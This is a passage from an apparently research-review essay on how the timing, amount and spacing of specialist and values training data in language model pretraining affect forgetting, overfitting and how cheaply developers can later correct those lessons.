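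This also means a test given straight after the lessons can favour the wrong schedule. In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues trained every model on music until it stopped improving. The models then predicted music about equally well, but those that had seen music in pretraining forgot less of it later. Values might work the same way, though experiments on music and chemistry can't show that they do.

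The best time to introduce material can also depend on how much of it there is. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) mixed specialist text into pretraining and repeated it many times. One model had already read its music text about 33 times when fine-tuning began, yet it overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model reading that text for the first time. The ordinary text around the music seems to have kept the model from memorizing it. A large collection of specialist text worked well from the beginning, while a small one did better if it came in later. A company with only a few good lessons about values might also have to choose when to introduce them.

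The table shows what each team varied. For Minder and colleagues, it covers only the comparison of the early and late models, and for Feng and colleagues, only the experiment with a fixed amount of music.

| Source | Timing or order | Amount | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tice and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minder and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
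| Kaczér and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bhatia and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| *The Finetuner's Fallacy* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

So the evidence that the timing of lessons affects values, separately from their amount, comes mainly from one team's models, with one pretraining run for each setting. No study in the table varied clock time.

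The timing does affect how quickly a developer can correct the lessons. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took the equivalent of one high-end chip running for about 20,000 hours. If a developer finds a mistake in lessons that began with the first token, removing it completely means repeating the whole run. If the lessons come in a short stage at the end, the developer can rewrite them and teach them again from a saved copy of the model with a tiny fraction of the computing, and so could try many versions in the time it takes to test one early start.
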